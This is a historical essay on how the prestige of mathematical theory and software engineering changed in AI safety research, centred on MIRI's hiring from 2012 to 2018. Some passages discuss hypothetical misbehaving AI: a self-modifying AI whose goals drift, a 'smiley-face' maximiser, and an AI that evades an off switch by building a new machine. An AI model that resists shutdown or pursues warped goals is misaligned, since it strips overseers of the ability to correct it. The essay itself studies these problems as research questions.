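# The changing prestige of theory and engineering in AI safety

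## Theory, engineering and how prestige can be observed

AI safety research tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Its technical side, also known as alignment research, looks for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend. According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, most of this work lies on a spectrum from experimenting with current systems to learn what will work to doing conceptual and mathematical research about future ones.

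In the early 2010s, the small AI safety community treated its problems as mathematics and tried to attract mathematicians. Ten years later, many employers in the field wanted engineers. It is harder to establish whether prestige shifted along with hiring, because nobody appears to have surveyed it and the answer depends on what counts as a sign of prestige.

### What theorists and engineers do

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what reasoning, goals and decisions are for an idealised agent, without training any models. The main centre for this work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI's Research* (2015), set out typical problems for students who hoped to join. One is to work out which action would be best for an agent that is part of a computer program describing a whole universe.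 The obvious method is to consider what follows from each action in turn. But the agent is a fixed part of a fixed program and will output exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it did something else. Soares wrote that no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals existed, even for someone with unlimited computing power.

Answers to such problems take the form of definitions and theorems. One result on Soares's reading list concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In this result, the players are programs that choose based on what they can prove about each other's behaviour. Theorems from provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about proof, make it possible to work out quickly what the two programs will do, even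 though their reasoning seems to involve an infinite regress.

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) described a theorist's work as reading mathematics books, pacing around, and trying to state and prove theorems, without ever thinking that the next step was an experiment. John Wentworth, another theorist, gave the organisation Nonlinear a similar account for *What is it like doing AI safety work?* (2023), a set of ten interviews. Wentworth could spend a whole day at a whiteboard while a colleague asked for examples and clarifications, and estimated that this made the theoretical work two to five times as productive.

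Other researchers can check a theorem, but whether it applies to real AI is a matter of judgement, and they disagree about it. Altair thinks that powerful agents do not exist yet, that today's models do not show the phenomenon in question, and that researchers do not yet understand the facts they already have. On this view, Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 by making sense of facts that were already known. A critic replied under the essay that if a theory explains nothing about current models or humans, there is no reason to trust it about future AI, and asked why anyone should give such work "money or status". The critic also thought computation might be a lucky exception, since most concepts do not formalise so neatly. Turing's example shows that this kind of research can succeed, but it does not help much in predicting which attempts will.

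Empirical alignment researchers train, test or inspect machine-learning systems to learn how to make them behave as intended. Much of this work is done by research engineers, who build and run the software and experiments and usually don't need a doctorate. In its job advertisement *Research Engineer*, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, sought someone to run experiments on large language models, build tools for training and evaluating them, and turn the results into papers. One safety job at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included writing scripts that produce test questions for models.

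Theorists and engineers also spend their days differently. Alex Turner, who had moved from whiteboard mathematics to empirical work, told Nonlinear that an empirical day meant about six hours of coding, one of reading and one or two of conversation. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, built web interfaces through which contractors supplied data, checked that they had understood the task, and on other projects adjusted algorithms to improve the results. Ethan Perez liked being able to write something during the day, run it overnight and look at the outcome in the morning. Engineers can see whether their code runs and whether a conference accepts their paper, while a theorist can be stuck for weeks without such feedback.

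These interviews took place around 2022, and their description of engineers' work is now dated. In late 2025, MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They were moving towards having AI agents write whole features while senior engineers catch the bad designs.

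A research scientist is hired mainly to propose and lead research, and traditionally has a doctorate or a publication record. Chip Huyen's *Research scientist vs. research engineer* gives the usual division, in which scientists supply original ideas and engineers set up the experiments that test them. But it adds that on some teams the two do the same job, and it attributes the separate titles mainly to bureaucracy.

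Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI built with roughly current machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. This work is often empirical, but it can also be theoretical work done with pen and paper.

Most of the people in this history belonged to overlapping communities. MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, also started the web forum LessWrong. The rationalist community, a loose group of people who try to reason better and who took the dangers of AI seriously early on, grew up around the forum. Effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited money and time, supplied many of the recruits and much of the funding.

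The deep-learning turn is the shift of AI research in the 2010s to large trained neural networks, and of AI safety to experiments on them. In 2012 a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. Safety research followed later. In 2015 Soares still described MIRI's research as "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering". A note in the guide from September 2016 mentions a second agenda on machine learning, and one from March 2019 urges readers with a software background to apply as engineers. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* has a reading syllabus from August 2016 and a guide to machine-learning engineering for safety from November 2018. The list that accompanies *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) dates Anthropic,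 Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center to 2021. The analysis shows the number of technical researchers growing slowly until about 2020 and fast afterwards.

### Prestige, pay, headcount and scarcity

Prestige is the esteem a community gives a kind of work. It shows in whom the community seeks out, credits, listens to and imitates. Pay is one imperfect sign of prestige, because salaries also depend on rival offers. Huyen reports that research scientists are supposed to have more academic clout than research engineers and often earn more, so in that case pay matches prestige. But a good programmer can go to a bank or a search engine company, while few firms compete for expertise in provability logic, so engineers could easily earn more than logicians even in a community that revered logicians.

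Headcount is misleading in another way, because neither public fame nor the esteem of colleagues follows from the number of people in a field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time posts in 2025, eight of them at active organisations it classes under agent foundations. These figures are rough, because the author guessed the size of each organisation from team pages, LinkedIn and published output. One reader who was around in 2015 thought the estimate of about 50 for that year should be 30 at most. Even an exact count would not show which kind of work had more prestige. *Prestige Asymmetry in American Physics* (Martin, 2018) points out that in the late twentieth century more American physicists worked on condensed matter (roughly, solids and liquids) than on high-energy physics, yet high-energy physics was the field the public had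 heard of. Public fame is not quite the same as the esteem of colleagues, however.

Scarcity causes the most trouble. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage most limits what an organisation can produce, and employers will seek a scarce skill whether or not they admire it. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues at MATS, draws on 31 anonymous interviews with senior people in the field. Its types of researcher include Connectors, who build conceptual models and use them to choose experiments, and Iterators, who run experiments quickly and learn from the results. It reports that most small safety organisations grew up around the vision of a single Connector, who founded the organisation to hire people to pursue it. Such an organisation is short of Iterators and has almost no use for a second Connector. Anyone who judged it by its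 job advertisements would conclude that it valued Iterators more than Connectors, even though its one Connector decides what all the Iterators work on.

The match with theory and engineering is loose, because most Connectors can run experiments themselves. Still, yams and colleagues noticed that a complete account of how advanced AI leads to disaster seemed to count as "high-status", and that many aspiring Connectors applied to training programmes while few organisations wanted to hire them. This is roughly what we would expect if the work were admired but not in demand, though people may also apply because a big idea is easier to attempt than a big codebase.

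Demand can also change quickly. In the late-2025 interviews, organisations still preferred Iterators, but MATS reported that most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over running experiments day to day. The community's admiration probably wouldn't shift on the same schedule.

Physics has ranked theory above experiment for much longer, and scholars have been able to measure that ranking. Gingras and Wallace (2008), in *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*, listed the 500 most cited physicists for each year from 1900 to 2006, and the 500 most central in the network of authors whom other papers cite together, and looked for the Nobel laureates among them. Theorists usually ranked much higher than experimenters on both measures, but the prizes, also a respectable sign of prestige, did not follow that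 order. The Nobel committee almost always waited until experiments had confirmed a theory, and from the 1980s on experimental results clearly dominated the awards.

In experimental physics, building the apparatus earned less credit than publishing measurements made with it. In *Popular and unpopular ideas in particle physics* (1986), Perl complained that a student's most useful achievement might be an efficient trigger, the system that selects which particle collisions to record, but that the faculty would award the doctorate for one more measurement of a particle's lifetime. Perl, a former engineer, called this perverse because the field badly needed better detectors. In 2022, *Climate of the Field*, by Hansen, Smith and colleagues, still asked particle physicists and astrophysicists to review the role of "non-scientists" in authorship.

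Prestige rankings can also change. In *A Nobel Prize for Higgs and Englert*, the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin (2013) reminded physicists who resented the preference for theory that theorists had not always enjoyed the highest prestige. According to Hamblin, the atomic bomb and half a century of imagining Einsteins at the blackboard helped to overturn an earlier picture of "real" science.

### Signs of prestige and their weaknesses

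In AI safety, signs of prestige appear in recruitment criteria, job titles, authorship, the choice of research questions and what newcomers say about how well suited they are to the work.

Recruitment criteria show whom an organisation wants to attract, as when MIRI sought exceptional mathematicians, but recruitment posts are also advertisements. *Research Engineer*, a post from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, praises the employer's "influential academic papers" and lists the newspapers and magazines that have covered it. Employers also have reason to flatter people who are hard to recruit. A requirement that shrinks the pool of applicants, such as a doctorate, is better evidence than praise because the employer gives up potential hires by imposing it.

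Job titles have a similar problem. One candidate told Huyen that they chose a startup over a large company because the startup offered the title of research scientist, while the large company offered only research engineer. Evidently the candidate valued the first title more, and the startup could give it freely. At companies where researchers and engineers share the title "member of technical staff", titles can't show a difference in prestige between them.

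Authorship looks like firmer evidence. Huyen names "Attention Is All You Need", the Google paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, as a case where scientists and engineers contributed equally. But a long author list can hide who did what. In Perl's day, a physicist up for tenure had to attach a complicated explanation of each person's contribution. Some engineering also never appears in a paper. MATS found that leading AI companies separate research from implementation, the job of putting safety measures into products without making the models worse at everything else. Counting authors would miss many of the people who do that job.

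Who sets the research questions is perhaps the most telling sign of prestige, as the small organisations with one Connector suggest, but it is also the hardest to see from outside. Published agendas name founders and team leads, but an engineer who knows which experiments can be run soon can steer a project without being named. A founder may also set the agenda because they control the budget, whatever the staff think of their ideas.

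Newcomers' comments about their own fitness for the field show what they believe it demands. Perez told Nonlinear about an early aversion to the software side of projects, possibly due to insecurity about coding. Such doubts may reflect how difficult a skill is as much as how highly others regard it. Interviewers also mostly meet people who stayed in the field, and Nonlinear warned that the ten researchers it interviewed were not a random sample and were subject to survivorship bias.

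People discuss status openly mostly in forum comments, and those commenters are self-selected. In a thread under *Don't optimise for social status within the EA community*, one commenter ranked research above operations and philosophy above technical research, and another wanted to agree but had doubts. Two commenters can't be taken to represent the community. The critic who asked why agent foundations deserved "money or status" said in the same comment that they were an outsider who did not work on AI safety.

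## How the Singularity Institute and MIRI recruited mathematicians, 2012–2014

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, hoped to one day host a team that would build a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for an advanced AI whose goals stay good for humanity even as it rewrites its own code. The institute had less than a million dollars a year to spend. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote a series of forum posts about how it could reduce the risk from AI with more money, and several of his plans involved finding people who were extremely good at mathematics.

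### Why mathematics came before engineering

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser believed that an AI had to be designed for safety from the start. They explained why to three outsiders in October 2013, and the transcript appeared as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about a system's behaviour choose a different architecture from those who just want something that works with little effort. He expected the fastest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms, and neither he nor Yudkowsky knew how to make such a system safe afterwards.

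Yudkowsky worried most about an AI that modifies itself, because any change to its code might permanently warp its goals. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. After a thousand changes, the chance that the goals are still intact is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. Testing might lower the 1%, but Yudkowsky doubted that tests on a weak system reveal much about the same system once it is far more intelligent. He imagined an AI whose only means of making people happy is to make them smile. It passes ten thousand trials, and then it becomes able to cover everything in smiley faces. He therefore wanted the core of self-modification to always work, as a valid proof does. He expected the proofs to be about the AI's own reasoning rather than the outside world, for which he thought logic was a terrible fit.

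Muehlhauser argued more generally, in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), that a philosophical problem can become a mathematical one and then an engineering one. For example, philosophers wondered for centuries how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that finds them in seconds. Muehlhauser expected Friendly AI to develop the same way, and he described how far each of its sub-problems had moved from philosophy toward engineering.

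Muehlhauser worried about the step from philosophy to mathematics. He thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into machines, but much worse at turning a vague idea into mathematics without leaving part of it out. His example was Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for learning any computable pattern from data. Some very sophisticated thinkers had said that it solved the problem of learning from experience, but for subtle reasons it didn't quite. With a self-improving AI, a mistake like that could be fatal. He called this kind of work "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

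The institute's staff said the job was to formalise questions about reasoning and decisions, and then to solve them. At that stage they wanted to hire great mathematicians rather than great programmers, though they thought clever programming might matter later. Their models were Claude Shannon, who turned the everyday notion of information into a quantity, and von Neumann and Morgenstern, who defined rational choice with a few axioms. One reader doubted that the work would need "new fundamental math", arguing that existing mathematics can express most problems. The staff dropped the word "fundamental" but still expected to need new mathematics.

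### The search for exceptional people

Yudkowsky had set a very high standard for researchers well before the institute had a recruiting plan. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), he recalled having trouble explaining to an eager volunteer with a master's degree in chemistry that the volunteer "didn't have a hope". He had also met researchers at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He thought most of them were above-average scientists, but not in the class of John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, or Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. He complained that nearly all of them were rushing to write code when they should have been looking for a theory precise enough to allow stable self-improvement.

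A commenter replied that most innovation comes from gradual improvement of existing products, and that fifty people just clever enough for a chemistry master's were worth far more than one person of Yudkowsky's intelligence. The commenter expected general AI to grow out of services such as Google search. Another commenter would not have been surprised by a fifty-fold difference in productivity between weak and strong mathematicians, or between weak and strong programmers. A gap that large would justify looking for a few exceptional programmers as much as a few exceptional mathematicians.

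By 2012 the institute had formal criteria for the mathematicians it wanted to recruit. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that team members would need to create a lot of new mathematics, and so should probably be at the level of medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. They also had to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and so committed to reducing the risk from AI that no hedge fund could lure them away. He called such people "superhero mathematicians" and admitted that there might be almost none on Earth.

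The institute would therefore have to create some. Muehlhauser thought mathematical ability was even harder to change than the other qualities, so his plan started with people who already had it. The institute would teach them about AI risk and rationality, concentrate on the few who became deeply committed, and give the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of those a three-month trial. The reason for putting mathematics first was practical, since an employer has to select for whatever it can't teach.

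He also expected most of the eventual work to be on AI architectures rather than on what he called "Friendliness theory". The results might be dangerous in the wrong hands, so he wanted people who could keep secrets. Mathematical ability was thus required even of people who would spend much of their time designing a system.

In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Muehlhauser gave three reasons for recruiting young people: they are more open to radical ideas, they don't yet have careers and status to protect, and he believed they are better at inventing mathematics. The institute planned a summer programme on rationality, called SPARC, for high school students who were exceptionally good at mathematics, costing about $30,000. It also wanted to print the opening chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry, and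 give them to leading mathematics and computer science departments, where Muehlhauser said a surprising number of people already read it. With more money, it would sponsor events at the Olympiad and at TopCoder High School, a programming contest. It would also send out a list of open problems interesting enough to attract people who didn't care about AI risk.

Readers questioned the emphasis on youth. One asked whether the institute would turn away Edward Witten, the mathematical physicist, then 60, and the institute answered that of course it would not. Another cited a 1988 review in which mathematicians' output peaked in their late twenties or early thirties, then remembered having once cited studies that found middle-aged scientists the most productive.

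### People who wondered whether they qualified

Several people who read these posts wanted to help but couldn't tell whether they were good enough. One was a 20-year-old second-year university mathematics student who was already persuaded about AI risk and keen to become a researcher. The student had nothing yet to demonstrate their ability and asked how to find out whether they were capable. The institute replied with an email address and suggestions for study.

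When someone else asked for advice for young programmers, they were told that the institute needed "lots of help besides elite young math/compsci talent" and given the same address. One reader took this as a dismissal, and wrote that university professors don't tell students they are too stupid to contribute and the institute shouldn't either. Others disagreed, pointing out that professors do steer people away from some problems, and would suggest something easier to a graduate student who planned to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The programmer may not have felt rejected, but the answer did group programmers who asked how to qualify with the help needed "besides" elite talent.

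Another reader worried that people would rule themselves out. The institute had been asking those who did well in the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, to get in touch. Many of them probably put their result down to luck, so the reader suggested collecting the names of everyone interested, however untalented they thought they were, and letting the institute judge. These exchanges come from people who were already reading the forum and chose to write, so they leave out anyone whom the talk of superheroes had driven away earlier.

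### Objections to recruiting by mathematical talent

One reader, a young mathematician, thought it would be much cheaper to hire mathematicians of more average ability who met the other criteria. The mathematician wrote that a new theory needs a few people with lots of creative ideas and many others who can understand and develop those ideas until the next creative person sees what is missing. This approach would have meant a larger team with a wider range of ability. Another reader proposed grants for limited mathematical problems, which people could work on without first learning about AI or rationality.

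Many people objected to using the Olympiad to judge candidates. They argued that contest problems, unlike research problems, have known answers, and that many medallists had parents or teachers who noticed their talent early, with some receiving years of tutoring. One reader would rather have judged candidates by their original research. Defenders answered that few young people have done any, and that those who have usually had an adviser who chose the problem and guided them through it. One defender wrote that contests produced far fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. Muehlhauser had also asked for a medallist's level of ability rather than a medal, so people without medals could still qualify.

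Someone else asked why the plan seemed to involve one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, and a team of mathematicians, and who would catch his mistakes if nobody else on the team was strong in philosophy. This is a serious problem if, as the institute argued, the dangerous step is the one from philosophy to mathematics. Brilliant mathematicians who took the philosophy on trust could prove a theorem correctly without noticing that it was the wrong one.

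The longest dispute was about whether the institute needed mathematicians at all. One commenter argued that a Friendly AI would be an invention, and that inventors are rarely mathematicians. The Wright brothers, for example, needed little mathematics to fly. Their best tool was a wind tunnel, which they built after finding that they couldn't trust the published tables of aerodynamic data. Another reader offered Alan Turing and John von Neumann as counterexamples, and the first commenter answered that engineers had built the early computers. Tommy Flowers designed the Colossus in Britain, and Konrad Zuse built the Z3 in Germany, probably without having heard of Turing. The commenter added that mathematicians publish their work, so inventors can pick up what they need.

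The reply was that a team without mathematicians might not recognise the result it needed, and that nobody had published the relevant mathematics yet. The institute was in a hurry and would have to develop that mathematics as it went, as theoretical physicists sometimes do. The critic suggested that string theory, which has no practical applications, might be the right comparison.

Much of the case for recruiting mathematicians depended on a forecast that useful experiments would not be possible until it was too late. Theory sometimes comes before engineering, as Pearl's work on causality shows, but the Wright brothers are a good counterexample to the claim that it always does. They could build a glider, watch it fail and try again. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone would get a second attempt with a superintelligent AI, and in 2012 nobody had a similar system to test.

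### An example of the research

At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, researchers worked on the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma from Soares's reading list, in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports the results. Earlier theorists had found a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and betrays everyone else, but two such programs betray each other if their code differs even trivially. Having the programs simulate each other doesn't work either, because neither ever finishes.

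The researchers studied a program they called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise betrays its opponent. Suppose two FairBots meet. Let A stand for "the first program cooperates", B for "the second program cooperates", and □ for "it is provable that". By definition, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, where ↔ means "if and only if".

These two formulas seem to allow either outcome, since both programs cooperate if both find a proof and both betray if neither does. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove □P → P, meaning "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. The system can therefore prove □P → P only for statements that it can already prove, which is surprising because one would expect a reliable system to be able to prove it for any statement.

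The argument for cooperation then takes five steps, in which ∧ means "and":

1. The definitions give □B → A and □A → B.
2. Together these give (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each of them separately, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 3 and 2 combine into □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. Step 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with A ∧ B in the place of P. The system therefore proves A ∧ B.

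Since a proof exists that each program cooperates, each finds the proof it is searching for and both cooperate, even if they have different code or are written in different programming languages. If arithmetic is sound, no opponent can exploit a FairBot, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that the opponent will too.

Barasz and colleagues were not satisfied with FairBot because it cooperates even with programs that always cooperate, when it could do better by betraying them. They designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would betray a program that always betrays. The second proof has to use a stronger formal system, with an added axiom that arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate with a copy of itself.

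This work takes knowledge of provability logic and a sense of which definitions will lead to results. It also takes judgement to see that an old philosophical idea could be turned into a question about proofs. The idea is that players who reason alike should cooperate because each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. The work required no experiments. Two of the paper's six authors wrote a program to check the results, but it checked logic and did not test an AI system. The paper credits the cooperation proof to Vladimir Slepnev, who had set it out in an unpublished draft.

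The result relies on strong assumptions, such as complete access to the other program's code and unlimited time to search for proofs. Barasz and colleagues noted that a program that searches only for proofs up to some sufficiently large length would still cooperate, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended the logic to such limited agents. The proof is still in use, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives it again in an appendix.

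### The October 2013 conversation

That October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met with three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky opened by admitting that he often complained to the other two about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was.

Muehlhauser said that at the start of 2013 he had moved MIRI's focus from strategy research, which deals with questions such as how AI will develop and what anyone should do about it, to technical research. He did so partly because technical work more easily attracted "higher-g thinkers", *g* being psychologists' symbol for general intelligence. He was comparing technical research with strategy research, not mathematicians with engineers. He wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to think about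 strategy as well, and was getting some of the workshop participants to join a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Steinhardt thought this talk of the most intelligent people was oversimplified. He said that people have different skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the task. He also doubted that safety had to be built in from the start, and thought that people could add it later with more technical work. He and Amodei also questioned the smiley-face example, because they thought an AI with such a crude idea of happiness was unlikely to work well enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and smiles, but that the programmers would have misunderstood what it was pursuing.

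Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems were real and extremely hard, and for that reason he didn't want to attack them yet. He thought better AI would provide better tools, and he would rather wait for a laboratory where researchers could experiment on an actual AI than work in "our current laboratory of pure theory". Yudkowsky distrusted people who hoped to get by with approximations before they knew what an ideal solution would look like. He compared them to someone trying to build a theorem prover without understanding how one would work even with infinite computing power.

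Karnofsky also wanted MIRI to talk to people who worked on AI, like Steinhardt, and to rely less on whichever academics happened to pay attention. This puzzled Muehlhauser, who thought he already spent much of his time engaging academics. He suspected that they disagreed only about which academics to engage.

One of MIRI's best-known problems at the time was the Löbian obstacle. An AI that acts only on what it can prove has trouble approving a successor that reasons from the same axioms, because Löb's theorem prevents it from proving in general that whatever the successor proves is true. Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered this a barrier to safe AI, but Yudkowsky said that it might never arise in a real AI. He valued the problem because it was "crisp and mathy" and other people could work on it, which was true of very little else in Friendly AI. He estimated that stating it had been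 about half the work. So MIRI chose problems partly because it could hand them to mathematicians.

A second problem was not yet defined well enough to hand over. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that pursues a goal but has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks an input at regular intervals and stops when it reads a one. Yudkowsky said this missed the point, because the AI could build a new machine without that property. He wanted an agent that tries to stack red blocks as high as possible but doesn't put its hand in the way when someone reaches for the off button. After several more attempts, Steinhardt said he understood the question but believed that other problems had to come first. The two had spent a good part of the afternoon trying to agree on what the problem was, which was the philosophical stage of the work that Muehlhauser had described.

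When Karnofsky asked what Yudkowsky could do that academics could not, Yudkowsky said that he didn't really know. His best example was attacking one's own ideas, a habit common in computer security that he rarely saw in people who proposed designs for Friendly AI. Karnofsky thought these people simply hadn't taken the subject seriously enough to think hard about it. Steinhardt added that MIRI should not judge newcomers by their specific proposals during their first hundred hours on the subject, just as it would be unreasonable to judge Yudkowsky by how well he could implement a machine-learning algorithm.

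Yudkowsky remarked in passing that neural networks were still around but had lost. Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky replied that he meant an older style of neural network, whose supporters were proud of not understanding how it worked. This was a year after the 2012 image-recognition contest, and Yudkowsky, MIRI's most prominent thinker, was not following the field closely.

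### How high theory stood

Some contemporaries thought the admiration for mathematicians had gone too far. Under Muehlhauser's post on the Friendly AI team, one commenter accused the forum's members of having an "especially strange mathematician fetish", and another said that the institute's core people nearly equated mathematical talent with philosophical talent. A reader guessed that the interest in the Olympiad came from knowing Paul Christiano, a silver medallist who worked with the institute and later co-wrote the paper on cooperation. Someone answering for the institute denied this, writing that "we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul". The critics were hostile and the answer was partly a joke, but both sides assumed that the institute admired mathematicians.

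Muehlhauser's reading group is better evidence than the slogans. He invited people who had come to do mathematics to help think about the institute's strategy, in which they had no special training, and a shortage of mathematicians would not explain why he did so.

The recruitment posts are weaker evidence, because they were also appeals for money. Muehlhauser ended his five-step plan by saying that every step required funding. One hostile reader complained that none of the institute's core people had done anything notable in mathematics, and thought the references to elite mathematics were meant to impress people who couldn't judge for themselves. If they were, the institute at least believed that its donors and readers admired mathematics.

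Much of this talk also treated mathematical ability as a sign of general intelligence. One defender of the Olympiad standard took it to mean a level of general intelligence or affinity for mathematics, and suspected that people said "IMO medal" partly because it was vaguer than "top 0.01%". Yudkowsky's examples of formidable minds were McCarthy and Norvig, who worked in mainstream AI. The institute also hoped to recruit at TopCoder, where teenagers compete at programming. It may have admired exceptional technical ability of almost any kind, and looked for it among mathematicians because contests had already sorted them. A later call for researchers at the level of a physics postdoc suggests that the preference for exceptional people outlasted the preference for pure mathematics.

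The institute's lack of interest in hiring programmers does not show that it looked down on them. It said it had nothing for them to build yet, and MIRI advertised for engineers a few years later, once it had such work. Yudkowsky's scorn in 2008 for people who rushed to write code is stronger evidence, because it had nothing to do with vacancies. He thought they were doing the wrong kind of work, and that serious people would be looking for a theory.

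Other employers don't seem to have shared the institute's interest in mathematics Olympiad medallists. When a reader claimed that quite a few companies already pursued them, a recent silver medallist said that this didn't match their experience at all, and a gold medallist said that nobody had contacted them in twenty years. A silver medallist from the informatics Olympiad, however, reported steady approaches from finance firms and technology start-ups.

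Within the institute, though, Yudkowsky had more prestige than the mathematicians. He decided which problems were important, and in October 2013 he next planned to describe more of them so that other people could start work. His authority came from his essays and his ideas about AI, not from published mathematics.

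## How MIRI turned to software engineers, 2017–2024

In the spring of 2017 MIRI began advertising for software engineers. Its senior staff had come to think AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected, and MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists AlphaGo among the reasons. Fairly general methods and a lot of computing power had taken a Go program from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best within months, without any large new idea. If AGI came soon, it would probably have a lot in common with the machine learning of the day, so MIRI wanted people who could quickly build and test safety ideas related to machine learning.

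The first jobs were internships of two or three months. Interns would reproduce recent machine-learning papers, try variations on them, and then move on to MIRI's own ideas. In its advertisement, *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* (2017), MIRI asked for strong programming skills and close familiarity with AI alignment, but not for machine-learning experience. Candidates also had to accept pay below the market rate. Yudkowsky had been out of touch with neural networks in 2013, but MIRI now advertised, in *ML Living Library Opening*, for someone to read about every significant development in machine learning, answer the staff's questions and help engineers find bugs.

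By December 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers, and to pay excellent applicants whatever they needed. In its fundraising post that month, MIRI explained why this seemed feasible. Until then it had looked for "productive pure researchers" who could work very independently, and they were hard to find. Engineers who could "help implement experiments we want to run" would be easier to hire. MIRI added that it was of course still very interested in the pure researchers. This wording presents the engineers as helpers. MIRI probably offered better pay more to compete for engineers than out of esteem for them, since in 2018 it raised intern wages to attract engineers who had other opportunities.

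MIRI was still attracting money and outside respect for its theoretical work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its funding earlier than planned, partly because a highly regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Logical induction is MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

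### Software in the service of theory

Soares, who set MIRI's strategy, and his colleagues gave the full case for engineers in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", but now believed it could efficiently turn the work of excellent engineers from many backgrounds into research progress.

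Soares used "progress" to mean deconfusion, MIRI's word for making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, even though he lacked Georg Cantor's talent, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn. Soares hoped to do the same for AI alignment, so that whoever eventually built AGI would at least understand the problem.

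Soares thought the confusion was dangerous because people could build AGI without resolving it. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of intelligence. It selected for passing on genes, but humans want things that are only loosely related to that, and they invented birth control. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's internal numbers little by little to improve its score. Soares feared it could also produce a system whose goals differ from those its designers trained it for. He couldn't state the problem precisely because he was still confused about what words like "optimization" and "aiming" meant.

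MIRI wanted its engineers to help develop an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand from the start, rather than improve existing models. Soares thought that even great progress in making current systems more robust would leave AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align. MIRI also wanted to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into code. The engineers would write software to test the researchers' intuitions, and tools for running such tests quickly, whereas the interns' task had been to reproduce machine-learning papers. Soares warned that the new methods would not be able to recognize pictures of cats anytime soon.

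The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language closely linked to logic. Each part of a Haskell program has a type, which describes the data it takes and returns, and the compiler rejects any program whose types don't fit together. Type theory, the mathematics behind this, can treat a type as a proposition and a program of that type as its proof. Soares told potential recruits to expect clear feedback from questions such as "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?"

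But a program that ran correctly did not count as progress by itself. Soares admitted that, for the moment, people would have to rely mostly on abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations, to judge whether a result had reduced their confusion. Engineers needed the theorists' framework to tell whether their working code mattered. The new directions had also grown out of ideas from three of MIRI's theorists, Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares wrote that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory, MIRI's account of rational choice, probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

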